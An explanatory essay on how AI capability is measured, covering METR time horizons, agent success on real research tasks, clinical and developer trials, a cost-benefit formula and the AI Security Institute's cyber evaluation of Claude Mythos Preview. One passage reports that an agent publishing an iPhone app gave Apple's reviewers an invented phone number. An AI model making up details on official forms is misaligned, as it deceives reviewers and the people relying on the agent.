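Outside analysts have found the trend in horizons more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of ten hours could be about four hours or 23 hours. METR also ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and including them would raise the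 horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

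### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the group needed longer ones. In May it warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

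In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes 27 hours of human work as about a working week, though it is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times for the new set of tasks are estimates, so the 27-hour figure is less certain than METR's earlier figures, most of which were based on timing people.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

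Those two findings are hard to fully reconcile. Perhaps a design can barely meet METR's standard and still not be one its researchers would use. Quoting only the first finding hides a year of progress, while quoting only the second makes the designs sound ready for use. Models did worse than people at another of the new tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to estimate how quickly models are improving at them.

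One likely reason for the difference is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is easiest when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can train models to do well on any task specified precisely enough to use as a benchmark.

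The 27-hour figure therefore can't be applied to other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found in earlier studies that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

### What researchers hand over at OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, reports that agents used by OpenAI staff completed, without help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. A team that mostly writes inference code should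 expect much less than 46%, just as a company with messy invoices should expect less than the test score.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September instalment under the same main title, explains how the company had been measuring success. An AI agent classified each session, and OpenAI estimated how long the task would have taken a person. The company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could distort the success rate considerably. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions are uncertain and 35 of the other 70 succeed. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

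In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. So if 60% of such tasks succeed, fewer than 30% succeed unassisted. The unassisted rate can understate an agent's ability, though, because a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished anyway, or may have changed her mind about what she wants.

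### Ramez Naam's factor of 33

Agents can have a horizon of 27 hours and still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

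Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmark designers choosing clear-cut tasks because a machine must be able to mark them right or wrong. He also finds that the gap has grown since June.

He got the six and nine hours indirectly, from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which forecasters convert into a METR horizon. The index puts many benchmarks on a single scale, like the one Ho and colleagues built. The conversion may overestimate the horizons. If success fell with task length as in the formula above, with b at 0.86, METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success would become about five and a half hours at 80%. That would be about 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Some of the factor of 33 may therefore come from the extrapolation rather than from the difference between tests and work.

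Critics also object that the two sides of the comparison involve different models. METR's 27-hour figure is for the best public models from any company, while OpenAI's researchers presumably use mostly OpenAI's own. This objection has little force against Naam's factor of 33, because he matched the models to get it. It applies better to his factor of 133, which compares OpenAI's internal horizon with an estimate for the most capable models of September. Anthropic's models might also do much better on real work than OpenAI's or Google's, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data detailed enough to check.

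The size of the gap also depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. METR's figure is 27 hours, about 12 times as long. That gap is still large, but only about a third of the gap at 80%.

Task selection also affects the comparison, because METR picks tasks with clear instructions, while OpenAI's sample contains whatever researchers chose to delegate. If they delegate only what agents are good at, the sample makes agents look better than they are. If they delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI's September report did find that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before. METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. If a newcomer needs ten hours for a job that an experienced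 colleague does in two, a five-fold gap could appear without any difference in what the agent can do.

One objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get an improvement from an idea that can't work. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. The table shows the effect for the agent in the earlier example, which has a two-hour horizon on possible tasks.

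| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |
| More than 20% | shorter still | none |

A modest share of impossible tasks cuts the 50% horizon by a third but the 80% horizon by four fifths. Once more than a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. This could help explain why Naam's gap is so wide at the 80% level. It could also explain why he finds such slow growth there, since better models can't do impossible tasks either.

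Growth looks faster at lower success rates. By the same formula, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of one length means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold between March and the autumn. It doubled about every four months, close to METR's 3.6 months. The estimate is rough because it assumes the sampled tasks stayed equally hard, but it doesn't suggest that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on tests.

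OpenAI could find out how much impossible tasks matter by having some of its researchers attempt a random sample of the same tasks without AI. Their success rate would show how much anyone could achieve. The company would also have to decide how to score an agent that correctly reports that a task can't be done. That is the right response, as it was with the missing crate, and a researcher who finds out after ten minutes that her idea is hopeless has learned something useful.

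Naam is probably right that agents do considerably worse on real research tasks than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI has acknowledged this about its own models, according to Newsroom America. But the factor of 33 combines the difficulty of real work with an extrapolation, a strict success rate and an unknown number of hopeless requests, and nobody has separated these effects.

### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

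OpenAI's data differ from METR's in both the tasks and the grading. Another METR study kept a benchmark's tasks and changed only the grading, which makes the cause of the gap much easier to identify.

SWE-bench Verified accepts code if it passes the hidden tests. In a real project, one of the maintainers who look after the code must also approve the change and merge it into the main version. According to daily.dev, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI agents. On average, the share they would have merged was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. METR (2026) concludes that maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests.

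That estimate accounts for maintainers disagreeing and sometimes rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed code that people had written, which gave a baseline approval rate. If they approved 80% of the human code and 40% of the AI code, for example, the adjusted rate for the AI would be 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%.

Some of the maintainers' complaints concerned code quality, but agents had also broken unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. The Decoder reports that functional errors like these accounted for many of the rejections. The maintainers had found wrong answers that the tests accepted, while OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, described earlier, had looked mostly for correct answers that the tests rejected.

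The agents were at a serious disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human contributors can revise their code and resubmit it after a maintainer comments. If a maintainer accepted 50 of 100 contributions at first and another 25 after one round of comments, the acceptance rate would rise from 50% to 75%. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores too literally, not as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study can't show how much of today's agents' code a maintainer would accept.

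### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. At about that time, the best models were solving more than 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The two scores don't measure the same skills, because freelancers do many things besides programming, but the coding score was a very poor guide to whether AI was ready for paid work in general.

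The 2.5% figure is for agents from October 2025. The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every 3.6 months, so the figure is probably a poor guide to what today's agents can do.

A client could not conclude from a 40% score on the index that an agent would satisfy them on four projects out of ten. The standard is strict because it counts a result slightly worse than the professional's as a failure, even if the client would have been happy to have it for a fraction of the price. But it is lenient in that it doesn't count the time a client may lose, perhaps a week, before finding out that a project has failed. The index also averages over many kinds of project, so an illustrator and a data analyst would need separate figures.

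### An agent publishes an app

All the comparisons so far found that agents did worse on real work than on tests, or at least worse than one might have expected from their test scores. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the reverse can happen. They call the alternative to benchmarks an open-world evaluation. In such an evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks in real conditions, and researchers study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In one example, Claude ran a small office shop with real customers and money. In another, Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

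In their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test whether a model can write this kind of code, but here the agent also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review. The agent got the app published with only one intervention that a better agent would not have needed, when it forgot where it had stored some login details.

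The whole experiment cost about $1,000. Writing the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also learned from the record that the agent had changed its approach without prompting to use less computation, which lowered the cost, and that it had given Apple's reviewers an invented phone number. Few employers would want an employee to make up contact details on an official form, but a benchmark that only checked whether the app was in the store would have counted this run as a complete success.

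Benchmarks can miss abilities like this for several reasons. Their tasks have to be short and cheap, because a designer who needs hundreds of runs can't spend $1,000 on each, let alone the roughly $20,000 that the C compiler cost. Nobody helps the agent past a CAPTCHA during a benchmark, though somebody often would in real use. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, which may be far below what an agent can do with plenty of time, money and occasional help.

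This kind of evaluation has weaknesses that benchmarks don't. One success in one attempt shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. Differences between runs can be larger than differences between models, so the method is unsuitable for ranking them. Each intervention also makes it harder to say how much of the work the agent did. An agent with internet access might find a solution that someone else has posted, and the internet will have changed if a researcher repeats the experiment a year later. The record of a long run can be so large that even an automated search misses something important.

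Success at one long task is also weak evidence of success at others. In the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, agents kept track of their work over long coding projects but were still unreliable at operating a computer by looking at the screen. The tasks they could manage this way were between a tenth and a hundredth as long as those they could manage in text.

How much a single success matters depends on who is evaluating it. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers. For Apple, one success was enough reason to prepare, since a spammer can run the same agent a thousand times and doesn't care if most attempts fail. A small business that needs one working app by the end of the month would want to see many more runs before relying on the agent.

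## Measuring whether people are better off

An agent that can publish an app won't necessarily leave anyone better off. Its operational value is the net benefit of using it in a given setting, after accounting for errors, checking and running costs. That value also depends on whether people can ask the system for the right thing, recognise a wrong answer, and fit the output into the rest of their work.

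A very capable system can therefore do little to help the people who use it. If a man tells a chatbot that he feels dizzy but doesn't mention that one side of his body is weak, it may tell him to eat something and rest when he needs an ambulance. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on when to seek care, uses a similar case to argue that the best reply to a vague question may be a follow-up question.

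A flawed system can also be very useful. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial of two AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes of a consultation. Both improved some measures of doctors' burnout but still made clinically significant mistakes. Whether patients also benefit depends on how many of those mistakes the doctors catch.

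### Models alone and people with models

In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench*, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. To find out whether chatbots help them, researchers have to test people and chatbots together. An Oxford-led trial did this by having members of the public judge medical scenarios with or without language models. The researchers also tested the models alone.

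Suppose that in such a study the models alone judge 90% of the scenarios correctly, and people without a model judge 50% correctly. A benchmark would provide only the first score. If people with a model also get 50%, they aren't benefiting from its knowledge, and a better way of asking questions may help more than a more knowledgeable model. If they get 90%, the model's own score is a good guide to its usefulness. If they get 95%, they are catching some of its mistakes.

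People with some medical training can diagnose written cases much more accurately with a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trild in which 68 students diagnosed such cases. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. But a written case already contains findings that a doctor would have to get from the patient, so the trial doesn't show how much the model would help in a clinic.

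A system can also do some of the asking. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Some prepared for a doctor's appointment with a plain chatbot, and others with one of two agents that followed a structured plan. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each person's health. People who used the agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

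All three groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether an agent is better than pen and paper. Participants also answered the survey right after the conversation, before anyone could know whether the appointment went better.

### Developers who felt faster

People can be quite wrong about whether a tool has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR with 16 programmers. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their own large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to.

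Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and reported their working time.

The researchers calculated the change in time as

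S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The researchers estimated S, the change in completion time when AI was allowed, at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the estimate corrects for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they took about 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken about 80.

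They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest several causes of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which had over a million lines of code on average. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well, so AI might have sped up people working on small or unfamiliar projects.

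Earlier experiments had mostly found gains. In one, programmers with AI finished 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server that passed automated tests. Becker and colleagues point out that models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Field studies found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

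The trial had only 16 developers, and its tools are long outdated. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

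In the follow-up, the original group's estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup, though the new interval includes zero effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, incorrectly states that the estimate was essentially unchanged.

The bigger problem is selection. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

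Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven would take nine hours each and three would take one hour each. If the developer submits only the seven to the experiment, the measured time saving is 10%, but the saving across all ten is 34%.

Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how large it is. In its progress report, METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially and that this trial design has become unreliable.

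Surveys avoid the problem of task selection but again rely on self-assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that its survey respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

Randomising by developer instead of by task would stop people from choosing their tasks with the random assignment in mind. But half the participants would have to give up AI entirely, and even more people would refuse to join. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks avoids some of these problems but makes the test less realistic.

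Results also differ by occupation and experience. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support workers' productivity rose by 14% to 15% with AI, and novices' productivity rose by 34%. The experienced developers in METR's first trial had much less to learn from a model.

### Novices in a laboratory

Novices don't always gain much either. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a use in which success would endanger other people. Models do better than experts on some written biology tests, and governments worry that the models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

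The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone and without instructions on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelling how someone might produce a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

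Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few successes the trial was unlikely to detect a real one. The 95% interval ranges from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

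Partial results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI completed the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

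The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, though people who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Unlike METR's developers, the AI users lost confidence in their tools over the weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

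The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. All are now outdated, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A government that wants to know how much help a novice could get today needs a new trial, preferably one that is larger or has easier tasks that more people finish.

### Better notes and similar outcomes

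In medicine, two trials in African clinics show how much the result can depend on what researchers measure. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then received comments from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients, so the model's advice never affected their treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

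The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. The advice removed some unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but added unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections.

A reader of written notes can't see what the health worker failed to notice or write down, so a plan can fit the notes better without suiting the patient any better. Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved enough to close only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

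A human check adds little if the person can't tell good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and chose the better ones only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

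The physicians can also make mistakes. The health workers would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so the effect might be different for simpler cases.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial that followed patients to see whether they recovered. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients in Kenya after a three-year diploma. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it.

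Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. At one, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the figures were 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so AI may have made no difference.

As in Nigeria, AI improved the written records, with reviewers judging the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%, and the reviewers considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about following the advice unjustified. Some of the tool's potential value was therefore lost because officers did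 not follow good advice.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose heart defect an officer found after AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. The child may have benefited enormously, but the tool's average effect could still be small, or even zero if other alerts led officers to make mistakes.

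The tool cost about four US cents per patient in model fees. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, that is $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, which is more than the fees, but the fees don't include the cost of building and maintaining the tool. A cheap system can be worth using even if its benefit is too small for a large trial to confirm.

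### Calculating the value

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Let p be the system's success rate in use and B the benefit of a correct output. If the output is wrong, a check catches it with probability d and someone redoes the work at cost R. Otherwise the error does harm H. Running the system and checking its work cost K each time. The average value per task is

pB − (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)H] − K.

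Suppose p is 0.9, B is 100, d is 0.8, R is 50 and K is 20. If the harm from a missed error is 1,000, the value is 90 − 0.1 × (40 + 200) − 20, or 46. If the harm is 5,000, the value is 90 − 0.1 × (40 + 1,000) − 20, or −34. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but using it is worthwhile only if the harm is below the break-even point of 3,300.

A positive value isn't enough if someone already does the job well. Suppose a person gets 97% of the tasks right at a cost of 60, with the same chance that a check catches a mistake. The organisation could also add a second check to the system's work, raising d to 0.95 and K to 50.

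| Way of doing the task | Missed error costs 1,000 | Costs 3,000 | Costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with one check | 46 | 6 | −34 |
| System with two checks | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Person with one check | 30 | 18 | 6 |

When a missed error costs 3,000, the system with one check is worth 6 per task, but replacing the person with it would lose 12 per task. The second check is worth its cost when a missed error costs 3,000 or 5,000, but not when it costs 1,000.

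A much less accurate system can be very useful when errors are easy to catch. Suppose a programmer asks for possible causes of a fault, and a quick test reliably shows whether each suggestion is right. If the system is right 30% of the time, a correct answer adds 500 units of value, a wrong one loses 10, and every attempt uses 20, then the average value per attempt is 150 − 7 − 20 = 123.

The formula's inputs are often hard to find. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that it is unclear how often AI errors escape human review in AI research, one of the fields that uses AI most. An organisation can estimate d by planting known errors in the work and counting how many its reviewers catch, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

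The formula also ignores correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects. It leaves out the value of work that someone redoes successfully, which would add 8 in the first example. It uses a single average for H, although one disaster may outweigh thousands of small mistakes. And it adds up gains and losses that may fall on different people, since a company can save money while its customers are harmed by its errors.

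### From silent trial to monitoring

Before an organisation uses a system, it usually knows B and K roughly but knows very little about the other numbers. It can find those out in four stages, each of which exposes more people to the system's mistakes than the one before.

In a silent trial, the system handles real cases alongside current practice, but nobody acts on its output. This gives an estimate of p on the real mix of cases without putting anyone at risk. The main difficulty is establishing the right answers. The study in Kano came close to a silent trial, and it needed a second examination for every patient as well as laboratory tests. A simpler trial might treat the staff's decisions as correct, but then every disagreement counts against the system, which can never appear better than the staff. A silent trial also can't show how people would respond to the output.

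Next, in a supervised pilot, a few people use the system for real work, and someone checks each output before it takes effect. The organisation learns what people ask for, how long checking takes and which errors are costly to fix. For a while it may pay for the work almost twice. A pilot is usually too small to catch rare errors, since 200 cases with no harmful error show only that the rate of such errors is probably below 1.5%. The first users tend to be enthusiasts, and reviewers may be more alert than they will be six months later. Without a comparison group, the organisation can also mistake enthusiasm for improvement. METR, for example, would have reported a success if it had only asked its 16 developers how things were going.

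A randomised comparison deals with that problem but costs far more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this is about 10,800 in each group, more than twice as many as in the Kenyan trial. The true requirement is higher still when chance assigns clinicians instead of patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians anyway, because an officer who had seen the AI's advice on one patient could hardly forget it with the next. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

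Trials are also slow. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and appeared in a journal a year later, when GPT-4o was well behind the best models. Its 14-day follow-up could also have missed benefits that take longer to develop.

After release, monitoring can pick up rare errors and changes in how people use the system, at a low cost per case. But it covers only what someone records, and it usually has no comparison group. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains from AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. This could mean that AI moved work from writers to reviewers, or that the teams took on harder projects. Releasing the system to randomly chosen teams first would help separate the two explanations.

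A company that wants ideas for slogans can skip most of this measurement, because a bad slogan wastes only a few seconds. Hospitals can't skip it, and neither can public offices that decide who receives benefits.

### What public offices need from a benchmark

Public bodies often look at benchmarks before they pay for any trial. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) drew on public administration research to work out what such a benchmark should contain. It should use realistic tasks that public offices perform or that have to meet the same requirements. It should link those tasks into whole processes, so that an early mistake affects later steps. It should also report what the system costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

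The whole process matters because deciding a case is only a small part of a public servant's work. Studies of past failures in automated government, including the Dutch benefits scandal, found that officials focused on the decision and gave too little attention to what came before and after it. An agent could score well at judging benefit claims but be useless at requesting a missing document or recording reasons that someone could appeal against.

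An average can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose an agent handles 97% of claims correctly when people write in the country's main language, and 77% when they don't. If nine claims in ten are in the main language, its overall score is 95%. Officials who see only that score won't know that the error rate is almost eight times as high for one group as for the other.

The researchers collected more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and used a language model to check them against the criteria. None met all the criteria. Only 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, and one paper reported both. Just eight process-based benchmarks were specific to the public sector, in areas such as the courts, climate finance and logistics.

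The exact counts are uncertain. People labelled 54 of the papers by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs poorly on whether a benchmark covered a whole process. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model's labels were generally more lenient than the human reviewers', which would strengthen their finding that no benchmark was complete. The labels were more lenient on realism and processes but stricter on relevance to the public sector, so some suitable benchmarks may have been missed. The search also covered only research papers, so it would have missed tests that a government runs privately. Still, fewer than one benchmark in fifty measured fairness, so complete benchmarks would be very rare even if the model had missed one.

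A benchmark that lacks some of these features can still be useful. For example, a benefits office needs to know whether a model fills in forms in the required format, and a benchmark can test that. Rystrøm and colleagues advise officials to treat each missing feature as a limit on what they can conclude from the score. To learn the rest, the office would have to run the agent silently on its own past claims, compare error rates across groups of claimants, and add up the cost of the whole process, including appeals.

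## Wording the claim

Ministers, buyers and journalists who rely on a test result usually read only a sentence or two about it, and bad wording can mislead them even if the evaluator did everything else well. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had to write a short summary of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous.

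### What the institute tested and concluded

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model began with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. In each attempt it could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

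The institute concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once it had access to the network. It declined to conclude the same about well-defended systems because nobody was defending the simulated network, many common security tools were missing, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts.

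Three complete attacks are enough to justify "capable" in this conclusion, and "at least" is right because the model may be able to do more. "Succeeds 30% of the time" would have been a much bolder claim, because the count is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed. The exact method used earlier for the invoices gives an interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate, and that covers only repeated attempts on this one network.

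Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same evaluation. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, doesn't mention that the network was weakly defended. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the jury was still out because the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it as reassurance. The institute had not tested well-defended systems, so it had no evidence that they were safe.

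### Two models with one name

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts (exact interval 26% to 88%), which isn't clearly better than the earlier checkpoint's 3 of 10. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The newer checkpoint also solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

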